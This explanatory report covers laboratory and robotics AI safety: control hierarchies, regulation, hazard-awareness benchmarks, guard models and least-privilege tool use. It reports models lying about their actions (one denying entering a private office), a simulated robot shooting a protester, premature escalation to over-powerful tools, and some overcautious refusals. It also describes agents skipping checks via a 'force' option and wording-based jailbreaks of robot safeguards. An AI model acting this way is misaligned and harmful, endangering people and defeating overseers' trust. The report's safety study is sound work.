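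A narrower finding about opportunity does carry over, with some caution. Hospitals that took the old needles away did better than the hospital that left them within reach. The explanation requires only that the dangerous option remain available to whoever makes the choice, not that nurses be tired or forgetful, so it would apply equally to a dangerous command left on an agent's list. This is still an argument by analogy, and nobody has run the equivalent trial with laboratory agents, but it needs fewer assumptions than transferring an odds ratio from hospitals to agents.

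### A test for any control

Wayne describes a long discussion over whether a confirmation box that makes the user type the full name of a database is an engineering or an administrative control, and he thinks either answer is reasonable. For an embodied agent, it is more useful to ask whether a control still holds if the model decides wrongly than to debate which tier it belongs to.

"Wrongly" should include more than overlooking a hazard. The model might see the danger and underestimate it, or treat a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing the task and look for a way round. Six common controls compare as follows:

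| Control | Does it hold if the model decides wrongly? | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | No | The model applying the rule to this case and following it |
| Safety training | No | The model recognising the danger and choosing a safe action |
| Guard model | Sometimes | The guard model catching what the first model missed |
| Coded check | Yes, for the conditions in the code | Correct code, correct readings, and no way for the agent to edit or skip the check |
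| Hardware interlock | Yes, for the condition it senses | A working sensor and switch, and regular maintenance |
| Missing tool | Yes, for that action | No other tool that can produce the same effect |

The guard model is separate from the first model, so it can block a bad plan. But it relies on recognising danger, as the first model's training does, and if neither model can identify the solvent from its nickname, both will let the plan through. How much protection a guard model adds depends on how much its mistakes differ from the first model's.

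Developers can often move a control from the top of the table towards the bottom. At one of Wayne's former jobs, the team had a policy of releasing new software only at quiet times of day. They later added a line to the release program that stopped it with an error at busy times. The rule about the extractor fan on the bench could be changed in the same way. A few lines of code in the controller would read an airflow sensor and keep the hotplate off when the reading is too low, so the control would not depend on the model knowing what petroleum ether is.

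But Wayne adds in a footnote that the release program had a "force" option that skipped the check. This may be sensible for a person in an emergency, but it makes the check optional for an agent that can type the option itself, which puts the control back at the top of the table. The full-name confirmation box has a related weakness. It works on people because they are used to typing the name of the harmless test database. A model has no such habit and could copy the required name from the box.

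An agent may also still be able to do what a removed tool did. For example, removing the "set temperature" command achieves little if the agent can still run any program on the computer that controls the hotplate.

A control that passes the test is independent of the model's decision, but it may not be sufficient. The hotplate interlock passes, for example, but it won't stop the model from pouring solvent into nitric acid. For a context-dependent hazard like that, training and a guard model may be the only controls that could detect the danger, and a developer who dropped them because they failed the test would make the bench more dangerous. However, the test does rule out counting training and the guard model as protection when assessing what happens after the model has made a mistake.

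### The York ranking

Safety engineers at the University of York have approached the same problem through assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system is safe enough. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two traditions. Downstream safety, the older one, means assessing a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on a particular kind of road at particular speeds. Upstream safety means assessing the general model before anyone has given it a specific job, for example by checking whether it can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

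A model's hazard awareness comes mostly from its developer, who trains it to be careful in general without knowing where the bench will stand or how close the technician's sleeve will be to the hotplate. Whether the technician gets burned also depends on those details. A high score on a test of general hazard awareness therefore leaves much of the work of preventing burns to be done in the lab where the model is used.

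McDermid and colleagues also suggest a ranking of controls for AI systems, which they present as tentative. The examples from the bench are only illustrations:

1. Engineered controls outside the model that engineers can assure by conventional means, such as the thermal cut-out.
2. Controls outside the model that themselves use AI, such as a camera system that stops the arm when it detects a hand.
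3. Human control, such as a technician who approves each heating step or presses a stop button.
4. Controls inside the model, including its safety training.
5. Hybrids of these.

The ranking agrees with the working test on the main point, since it places conventional controls outside the model first and the model's own caution well below them. Unlike the test, it also separates conventional controls from learned ones. A thermal cut-out and a camera system are both outside the planning model, and either can work when that model is wrong, but engineers know how to verify a cut-out and are much less sure how to verify the camera system's learned detector.

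Human control is harder to place in the hierarchy. A technician with a stop button clearly passes the working test, because the button works regardless of the model's output. But this control depends on the technician noticing every problem and reacting in time, and the workplace hierarchy ranks such measures near the bottom. McDermid and colleagues are unsure whether human control belongs above controls inside the model.

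Their doubt seems justified. CISA and its partners recommend keeping people involved in important decisions, because operators supply context and can catch errors. But they warn that when AI acts directly on a process, problems can grow before an operator notices. They also warn that false alarms wear operators out and that people who rely on an AI system may lose the skill to work without it. An attentive chemist who reviews one plan an hour probably adds more than the model's own training, but a technician who approves 300 plans a day, nearly all of them fine, may add very little. Whether human review ranks above the model's training therefore depends on the reviewer's workload and the time available.

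"Human control" also covers several arrangements. A page by the University of York describes a progression from operating a system directly, through intervening in or overriding it, to relying on an automated off switch. The human's control becomes less direct at each step, so the human needs more confidence in the machinery that carries it out. Switching a system off isn't always simple, either. A car can pull over, but a ship may have to carry on for days to reach port.

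Hybrid controls are hard to rank. A thermal cut-out plus a well-trained model should be at least as safe as the cut-out alone, provided that people don't neglect maintaining the cut-out because they trust the model. It makes more sense to assess each part separately and then consider how the parts could fail together.

### What agencies, standards bodies and lawmakers accept

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA in the United States, published the most direct official statement on language models in safety roles. Their guidance is for critical infrastructure operators that use operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam's controls. The agencies say AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments, because it may not be reliable enough to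 make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

The guidance doesn't rule out all learned components near machines. Its examples of AI use include small, pre-trained models inside some modern controllers, for tasks such as keeping a process in a known safe state. The same list places language models in the business network, where they might work on data exported from the plant. A laboratory agent that turns a chemist's sentence into a hotplate setting combines language models with equipment control, which the guidance mostly keeps separate.

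For AI that acts on equipment, the agencies recommend limiting its control without a human in the loop and providing failsafes that return the process to ordinary automation or manual operation. They also recommend that operators set performance thresholds below which a non-AI system takes over. These measures resemble those at the top of the York ranking, with human control added.

The guidance is limited as evidence. It is explicitly voluntary, and it gives no error rate for current models and no target rate, so readers can't tell how reliable a language model would have to become before the agencies changed their minds. Models have also improved a good deal in the year since. The advice is best understood as a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof.

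ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety, addresses the question of proof more systematically. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing the right thing at the right moment. The report sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can assess them with existing functional-safety standards, can assess them with additional methods, or have no adequate method. A large language model that decided when to cut the heat would probably belong in the last group.

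TR 5469 also separates AI that performs a safety function from AI elsewhere in the machine that affects how often the safety function has to act. The planning model on the bench is of the second kind. If it orders too much heat every week, the thermal cut-out has to work every week, and any weakness in the cut-out will show up sooner. Hazard awareness is valuable even if it isn't counted as a safety function, because it reduces how often the cut-out has to protect the technician. A technical report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC took up a follow-on technical specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

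European law is binding and more permissive than the nine agencies. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, lets manufacturers use machine learning in safety functions but subjects some of these uses to outside assessment. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Some sources still give the uncorrected date, 14 January; IBF Solutions lists the official correction in a table of the changes. The older Machinery Directive remains in force until the new regulation applies.

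The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that a third party must assess. They include vehicle lifts, cartridge-powered fixing tools, and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that such components' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity could considerably increase both the probability and the severity of harm. Software that performs a safety function and is sold separately also counts as a safety component. A company that sells a guard model to stop robots from hurting people could therefore be treated as a seller of safety components, like a company that sells light curtains, and also need a third-party assessment.

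It is unclear whether some models count as "self-evolving". The preamble exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A model whose developer has stopped training it can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line, so it fits neither the term nor the exemption well. Intertek (2025), a certification company, reads "self-evolving" as covering behaviour learned in training as well as learning that continues in use. This is sensible, because a model is still opaque and dependent on data after training stops. However, Intertek's reading is not legally binding, and companies like it carry out the assessments.

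The regulation also requires that if a component of an ordinary protective device is missing or fails, the machine must not start or its moving parts must stop. A language model has no such safeguard by default. When it fails to recognise a hazard, it writes a plan that looks like any other, and the machine carries on. The same annex requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", which limits how far a manufacturer can rely on an alert technician.

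Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP stresses that the essential health and safety requirements for machines still apply in full in the meantime. But Ståhl and Romani object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026) that manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards during the gap, and standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

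One example is a forklift whose AI system is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. A colleague of the driver steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't recognise them as a person, and the brake doesn't engage. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. The automatic brake doesn't rely on the driver noticing the hazard, but it still fails because it depends on a model recognising what is in front of the forklift.

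The 2026 regulation also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which affects agents like the one on the bench. According to the preamble, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, while systems intended solely for automation or convenience do not. A provider could therefore describe a planning model as automation and stay outside that part of the definition, however much safety at the bench depends on the model's caution. But the definition also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. If a planning model can start a fire by misreading a nickname, and there is no cut-out between it and the hotplate, it would be hard for the provider to argue that the model falls outside this second part.

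## How well models recognise physical hazards

A model's hazard awareness protects the technician only when the model decides correctly, so a laboratory needs to know how often that happens. Success rates published since late 2025 range from over 90% to about a third, depending largely on what researchers showed the model and asked it to do.

### Where a model's caution comes from

A language model learns a lot about burns and poisons from ordinary text. Its developer then trains it for safety, either by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by scoring its answers and adjusting it to favour the ones that score well (reinforcement learning). This training doesn't cover the details of a particular workbench, such as a robot arm that drops anything heavier than two kilograms.

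The laboratory can put facts like this in the system prompt, together with its safety rules. Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on laboratory scenes in *LABSHIELD*. When they removed the explicit safety rules from two models' instructions, the models' safety performance fell substantially.

Developers can also have the model reason before it acts by writing out what is on the bench, what could go wrong and which actions are safe. The extra computation takes time, which is usually available during planning but may not be while a robot arm is moving.

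A guard model adds a separate judgement. Since it doesn't have to complete the task, its developer can train it purely to judge danger.

### From camera image to refusal

Take the waste bottle of nitric acid again. The chemist types "empty the flask into the waste bottle", but the flask holds leftover solvent, so the agent should refuse and warn the technician. It can go wrong at any of five steps:

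1. **Perception.** The model has to see that the flask contains liquid and read the label on the bottle. Clear liquid in clear glass is hard to see, and the label may be facing the wall.
2. **Knowledge.** It has to know that nitric acid can react violently with organic solvents.
3. **Judgement.** It has to connect this fact to the requested action, because the two liquids are harmless while they stand apart. It also has to rate the danger as serious enough to refuse, instead of deciding to pour slowly.
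4. **Timing.** It has to reach this conclusion before the arm tilts the flask.
5. **Follow-through.** It has to actually withhold the command. A model can write an excellent warning and send the pouring command anyway, or refuse to pour and then rinse the flask into the same bottle.

All five failures end with solvent in the acid, but they need different fixes, so the most useful tests show which step failed. For example, a second camera may fix a perception problem but won't help a model that underrates the danger.

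### Injury reports as test cases

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (September 2025), covers most of these steps. The researchers started from a US database that collects records of roughly 500,000 injuries a year from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. In one record, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

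The researchers took injury records from 2023 and rebalanced the types of injury so that common ones would not dominate. One AI model turned the records into short scenarios, each with an action that a robot or assistant might take. In the pill case, the action was to tell the grandmother at once and point to the child. Another model criticised the drafts until they were good enough. Five people then answered four questions about each scenario: which injury was most likely, how severe it would be, how the action would change the danger, and how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. The researchers discarded scenarios on which the raters disagreed and kept 319.

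The researchers also generated 287 short videos. In 94, somebody faces a realistic injury, and the rest are harmless but potentially confusing. Here the model also had to name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. For a third test, they paired 164 images with a physical limit, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and asked the model to point to the objects it could handle.

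| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury, from text | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge whether the risk is highly severe, from text | 88.7% on average for the same models |
| Judge how an action changes the danger | 74% for the top models |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% for the top models |
| Find the last moment to intervene, from video | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
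| Keep to a stated physical limit, from an image | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

An average score of 92.3% means about 25 wrong answers out of 319. The models chose from four options, which is easier than identifying a danger nobody has mentioned, and the researchers had removed ambiguous scenarios. The result is good evidence that large models could identify common causes of injury, but much weaker evidence that they would detect a danger on a bench.

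The 74% score for the effects of actions is more relevant to an agent, which has to judge its own next step. A model that always answered "no effect" would have scored 38%, because that was the right answer for 121 of the 319 scenarios. The action increased the danger in only 41 scenarios, so a model had few chances to approve a harmful action, the mistake that would injure someone.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27% lower on video than on text and GPT-5 scored 40% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop. Both tests drew on the same injury database, so the drop is probably due more to trouble with perception than to missing knowledge.

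For physical limits, the researchers counted a violation even if a model pointed to five suitable objects and only one forbidden one. This is a reasonable standard for a robot, because one bad grasp can cause harm. Many of the leading models' mistakes involved the shape and type of the gripper, such as choosing a grip from which a lopsided object would swing loose.

Some violations had little to do with physics. In one example, the rule was that the gripper must not touch anything hot from friction, and the image showed a climbing rope, part of it glowing and smoking. The instruction was to point to the items that "meet your constraints". The model correctly identified the glowing section as dangerously hot, but it interpreted the instruction as a request to find violations and gave that section's coordinates as its answer. An arm following that answer would have reached for the hottest part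 of the rope.

Jindal and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced violations, especially in small models, though GPT models did not improve consistently between medium and high reasoning effort. Small models generally did worse than larger ones. GPT-5 mini, for example, was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming injuries. This gap matters because robots often need fast answers from an onboard computer, which favours small models.

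Further training helped even more. The researchers trained a Gemini model for robotics on 200 images with stated limits and worked reasoning that listed every object, marked each as allowed or forbidden, then pointed only to the allowed ones. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations. The resulting model violated the limits less often than any of the major models, and its reasoning was half as long.

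Two hundred examples is a small training set, so a laboratory could plausibly do similar training for its own equipment. But the training images were made with the same method as the test images. Part of the gain may come from learning the test's format, including what "meet your constraints" meant, and that part wouldn't help on a real laboratory bench.

### Laboratory scenes

Sun and colleagues tested models in a setting closer to the imagined bench. They used a robot with cameras on its head, torso and both wrists to photograph a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and built 164 tasks around the images. The tasks range from a single grasp to long procedures, and from harmless to highly dangerous. The correct response is to stop and alert someone if the hazard is moderate, and to refuse if it is severe.

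The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, as well as open-ended ones that required them to list the unsafe factors, explain what could go wrong and write a plan. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the leading models on multiple choice, with 78.5%, compared with 92.0% for people with training in the field. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the open-ended questions, with a safety score of 53.7, compared with 87.3 for people.

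The safety score averages ten different measures, so 53.7 does not mean that GPT-5.2 behaved safely in 54% of tasks. Its components are more informative. GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors on the experts' lists, but only about 42% of the factors it named were on those lists. In the more dangerous tasks, it underestimated the risk 32.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so 22.9% of the time and people 5.5%. (The models' percentages fit a set of about 70 such tasks, so the two models differ by only seven tasks.)

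Sun and colleagues say explicit reasoning makes models underestimate dangers less often, but their results are mixed. The o3 model reasons explicitly and had the best multiple-choice score, yet it underestimated 45.7% of the serious dangers. GPT-4o, an older model without that kind of reasoning, underestimated 28.6%. A laboratory that chose its agent by multiple-choice score could end up with one of the less cautious models.

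One cause of failure was difficulty seeing clear glassware. Maps of the models' attention showed that it was concentrated on opaque, high-contrast objects, with little on clear containers. Such maps are an imperfect guide to what information a model uses, but other results also suggest that vision was a problem. Sharper images consistently helped the models recognise glassware and hazard symbols, and close-up views from wrist cameras were more useful than distant views for judging fine-grained hazards. Sharper images and closer views are inexpensive improvements to include when designing a bench.

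The study covers models from 2025 and early 2026 at the latest, and current models would probably do better. It tests only answers about photographs, so it can't show what a model does when it is controlling a robot arm.

Models may also be unreliable at checking other models' plans. Sun and colleagues had an AI judge based on GPT-4o rate how workable and safe each plan was, and separately measured how many plans matched those of human experts. People's plans scored 88.4 with the judge, and 85.4% of them matched. GPT-4o's plans scored 78.4, but only 32.9% matched. Some of the unmatched plans may have been safe alternatives, but such a large gap suggests the judge was too lenient.

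### Guard models and false alarms

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents two guard models trained specifically to recognise physical dangers. Each takes an image and a written description of a proposed action, and returns a verdict, a type of risk and a description of the hazard. With two and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), they are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

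The training data pair images with actions, because danger comes from the combination of the two. A power strip below a potted plant is harmless until somebody waters the plant. Choi and colleagues systematically varied such cases by adding other hazards, replacing watering with moving the power strip, or removing the power strip so that watering became safe. This gave them 15,100 pairs of images and actions, about half of them harmless. For the main test, they made 329 new cases from real photographs of homes, laboratories and other places.

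On these photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, with 58.4% correct. The larger of the new guard models got 54.3%, and people got 85.6% on a sample of the cases. About half the cases were harmless, so a guard that called everything dangerous would have scored about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to calling everything dangerous, as it flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases.

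Suppose the bench agent takes 1,000 steps a week, ten of them dangerous. A guard with this error rate would raise about 825 false alarms among the 990 harmless steps, and the technician would soon approve everything without looking. The false alarm rate on a real bench would probably be lower, because Choi and colleagues designed many of their harmless cases to resemble dangerous ones. But even a guard that flagged 5% of harmless steps would raise about 50 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

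The specially trained guards produced fewer false alarms, but in simulated household tasks they also caught fewer of the dangerous steps than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A laboratory has to choose between more false alarms and more missed dangers. If a missed danger could cause an explosion, many false alarms may be acceptable, as long as someone still reads the alarms.

The models' mistakes also depended on the type of danger. General-purpose models tended to predict fire, electric shock, slips and cuts, which are often easy to see, and to miss crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. This is a problem in a chemistry laboratory, where a hazard may give no visible warning, as in the waste-bottle example, where nothing looks wrong until the liquids mix.

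Choi and colleagues then gave the guards' findings to planning models and checked whether the planners chose the precaution that people had recommended. When the findings had the right type of risk and the right hazard, the planners did so 90.4% of the time. This fell to 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong, and to 28.4% when both were wrong. On the real photographs, GPT-5.1 identified the actual hazard in only 33.4% of the cases where it had correctly flagged a danger, and the larger specialised guard in only 14.6%. For now, when a guard raises an alarm, it is better to stop and call a person than to let the planner fix the problem itself.

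The two guards take about 0.5 and 0.7 seconds per check, which is quick enough for a step in a plan but slow compared with the reaction time a protective stop needs. They can't detect a lit burner outside the camera's view. They also evaluate actions described in words, so they can't check the movements of a manipulation policy that steers the arm directly. Choi and colleagues tested their guards on images and in simulation, but not on physical robots.

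### Models at the controls

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then simulated with the model controlling a robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the text version. When they controlled the simulated robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and did much worse. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

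Because the models and situations were the same, a lack of knowledge about knives and toddlers can't explain the difference. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The comparison suggests that good results in text, like the 92.3% in ASIMOV-2.0, can greatly overestimate how safely a model will act.

In the same experiments, Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. A laboratory that relies only on the agent's own reports could overlook many near misses.

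Other tests from the autumn of 2026 found large differences between current models. *LEASH* (2026) introduced a set of robot tasks called RoboRisk, on which six models had harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. The choice of model can therefore change the risk more than eightfold, at least on these tasks. Some of the models were also overly cautious when people were present.

In the RoboHarm test, the research group Robocurve gave three AI systems control of real two-armed robots and asked them to carry out five plainly hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reused four of the instructions with six models, four of which refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll. A doll can't be hurt, so a model that complies hasn't necessarily failed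 to recognise a danger. But the instructions also involved a burner and a toaster, which are dangerous regardless of how the model interprets the doll.

A model can also recognise a person and still make a bad decision. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had models steer a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then went on with the delivery. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. This is encouraging, but 30 runs of a scene without a shooting rule out only shooting rates above about 10% in that scene, with 95% confidence.

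Google DeepMind has also moved its tests from answering questions to controlling equipment. It introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026. ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model that plans a robot's work and passes instructions to a second model, which turns them into movements. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is often the right response at a lab bench, for example when the model can't read the label on a waste bottle and would otherwise have to guess what is inside.

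Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new planner did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following physical limits and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear. When asked to find a critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3% of the time and off by 0.96 seconds on average. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 1.4 metres in that time. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind describes its models' ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

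Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Parada (2026) presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Researchers have bypassed robots' model-level safeguards with wording alone, although Google reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

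Eide and Holt (2026) point out in *ARC* that a model can do well on such tests and still fail in physical arrangements the tests didn't include. Tests of the model alone also miss sensor errors, imprecise motors and problems that arise over a shift of several hours. Eide and Holt's company proposes its own certification scheme to fill this gap, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the objection is correct.

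### The kettle, the mug and the hand

Despite these error rates, there is a strong case for hazard awareness. Barez (2026), a critic of the approach, describes a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle in *AI robots can go rogue*. The tilt, the flow rate and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A limit on the arm's force or speed would allow both, because the danger depends on what is under the spout.

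Many hazards depend on context. Handing someone a cup of hot coffee is fine if they are an adult but dangerous if they are a toddler. A designer can't write a limit for every combination of action and circumstances because there are too many to list in advance. A model that correctly interprets the situation can recognise a danger its designer never thought of.

Strict distance limits can prevent some of these injuries, but they also prevent useful work. For example, making the arm stop whenever a hand is within half a metre would keep it from scalding the child but also from passing the technician a beaker.

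Barez argues that a robot's safety should not depend on the model's decisions, because AI models struggle with real-time judgement in context and a physical mistake may be irreversible. Barez wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

The test results support Barez's premise. Even Gemini 3 Pro underestimated more than a fifth of the serious laboratory dangers in Sun and colleagues' tests. An engineer would not accept a machine guard that failed that often. Newer models probably miss fewer dangers, but the experiments with simulated robots give little reason to assume the problem has gone away.

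However, the proposed layers cover less than one would expect from the argument. A zone around people would keep the kettle away from the child's hand only if something detects the hand. If a learned camera system does the detecting, the zone again depends on an AI being right, though detecting a hand is simpler than judging whether a whole plan is safe. A light curtain, which stops the machine when something breaks a beam, avoids this problem on a fixed bench but is harder to use in a kitchen. Laboratories can often build a cage around the robot, but Barez is mainly concerned with homes and hospitals, and believes nobody can build one there.

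Neither layer would help with the waste bottle, because the liquids can mix when nobody is inside the zone, and they will already have mixed by the time someone presses the emergency brake. Barez's argument is strongest for injuries caused by a robot moving too close to people. When the danger comes from the materials, a designer who doesn't want to depend on the model has to change what the arm can reach or have a program check the bottle's identity before the pour.

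Where neither is practical, the laboratory has to rely on the model's awareness. It can reduce the risk by mounting a camera on the arm's wrist where it can read labels, stating the rule about mixing waste in the system prompt, and training the agent to stop and ask when it can't identify a liquid. It should also test the agent at the actual bench, with the arm running and the usual bottles filled with harmless liquids, because a written quiz about chemical safety would miss most of the relevant failures.

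## Removing hazards and withholding capabilities

The waste-bottle accident can happen only if the arm can reach a bottle containing nitric acid. If the laboratory keeps the acid in another room, this accident can't happen even if the model misreads the label or doesn't know the chemistry. Elimination and substitution, the top two tiers of the hierarchy, protect people this way. For an embodied agent, a designer can take the hazard out of the workspace, choose a machine too weak to do much harm, or give the agent no access to the dangerous function (capability removal).

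Capability removal is the weakest of the three. Removing the solvent prevents a solvent fire no matter who operates the equipment. Taking away the agent's "heat" command restricts only the agent, so a technician could still misuse the solvent and hotplate, and a software error could restore the command.

### Changing the materials

The bench agent's recrystallisation uses 50 millilitres of flammable solvent. If this is hexane, a common ingredient of petroleum ether, and all of it evaporates, it makes about 9 litres of vapour. Hexane burns in air at concentrations of just over 1%, so the vapour could make roughly 800 litres of air flammable. A tenth of a millilitre of hexane could make less than 2 litres of air flammable.

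Some laboratory agents already work at this scale. On the Toronto chemistry bench in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, each reaction had a volume of 0.2 millilitres, about half of which was a solution in acetonitrile, a flammable solvent. The 28 reactions together used less than 3 millilitres of that solution.

Small volumes suit experiments that compare conditions, but not producing material. The agent would need 500 runs of 0.1 millilitres to replace one 50-millilitre batch. If somebody leaves a litre bottle on the bench to supply those runs, the fire hazard returns.

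Replacing the solvent has its own problems. Water can't burn, but many organic powders don't dissolve in it. Dichloromethane is hard to ignite, but its vapour is toxic. When makers of brake cleaner phased it out for environmental reasons, one replacement was n-hexane, which turned out to damage nerves. Chemists often have much less data on the new substance than on the old one, so a substitute can look safer only because it has been studied less. A language model would probably have less information about such a substance too, making it less reliable as a backup for recognising hazards.

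### Choosing a weaker machine

A 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, created a class for weak robots, called Class I. According to Taczała, a product manager at the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, a Class I robot weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons of force and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The limits apply to what the arm can physically do, so a strong robot with a software speed limit doesn't qualify. IBF Solutions says Class I robots face reduced requirements for their control systems, but it expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II.

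Even if all 10 kilograms moved at full speed, the kinetic energy would be ½ × 10 × 0.25², or about 0.31 joules. For comparison, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) analysed a factory robot with learned control and calculated a peak of 0.295 joules near people, below its threshold of 0.49 joules for a blunt, unconstrained blow to the hand. The robot used a speed limit to stay below that threshold. Meeting the stricter threshold for the head would have meant cutting its speed in the slow-down zone from 70% of normal to about 43%. Energy depends on the square of speed, so this would reduce the peak to about 0.11 joules. The change would be easy to make or reverse in the settings.

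Making a robot arm lighter helps more in collisions with heavy body parts than with light ones. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, explains this with the reduced mass of the robot and the body part, μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). For a given body part, the permissible speed is proportional to 1/√μ. Suppose a designer cuts an arm's effective mass from 10 kilograms to 2. If the arm hits a torso with an effective mass of 40 kilograms, μ falls from 8 to 1.9 kilograms and the permissible speed roughly doubles. If it hits a free hand of 0.6 kilograms, the permissible speed rises by only 11%, because an arm of either mass mostly knocks the hand aside.

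The same approach works for heat. Many laboratory hotplates exceed 300 °C, and hexane vapour can ignite without a spark at about 225 °C. A water bath can't exceed 100 °C while it contains water, so the agent could still use one to heat the flask to 70 °C but couldn't create a surface hot enough to ignite the vapour. A spark from the bath's switch could still ignite it. None of these measures stops the agent from pouring solvent into acid in the waste bottle, since a Class I arm is strong enough to do that.

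### Commands the agent does not have

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is to withhold every permission a program doesn't need for its task. Agents often get more than they need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether the current task needs them or not. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this partly to the fact that people value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and passwords at the start.

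That paper applies least privilege at several levels. At a lab bench, a developer can decide whether the agent sees a "set temperature" command, whether it may use the command during the current step, and which temperatures it may request. If the agent delegates work to a second agent, the developer can also keep the second from inheriting more permissions than its task needs.

If a developer leaves every command available and asks the model to use the powerful ones sparingly, the model may still use them when a more limited command would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how eleven models chose tools in 544 simulated scenarios, mostly from office and computing work. Each scenario offered three modest tools and three needlessly powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The modest tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such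 as a lost connection. Six of the models chose a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, although Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

Errors made premature escalation to powerful tools more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce this escalation. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of premature escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

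A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), labelled each tool's description with how powerful the tool was and ran the same scenarios on eight models. The labels reduced premature escalation by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models tried the modest tools first and then escalated anyway. Labels combined with an instruction to prefer modest tools worked better, but even the largest improvement raised the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool only from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to enforced limits.

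These were simulations of software tasks with models that are no longer the newest, so the percentages won't carry over to a laboratory. But the pattern resembles what happened at the hospital that introduced safer needles and left the old ones within reach. Losing the connection to the hotplate is also an ordinary event, and it's a bad time for an agent to have a more powerful command available.

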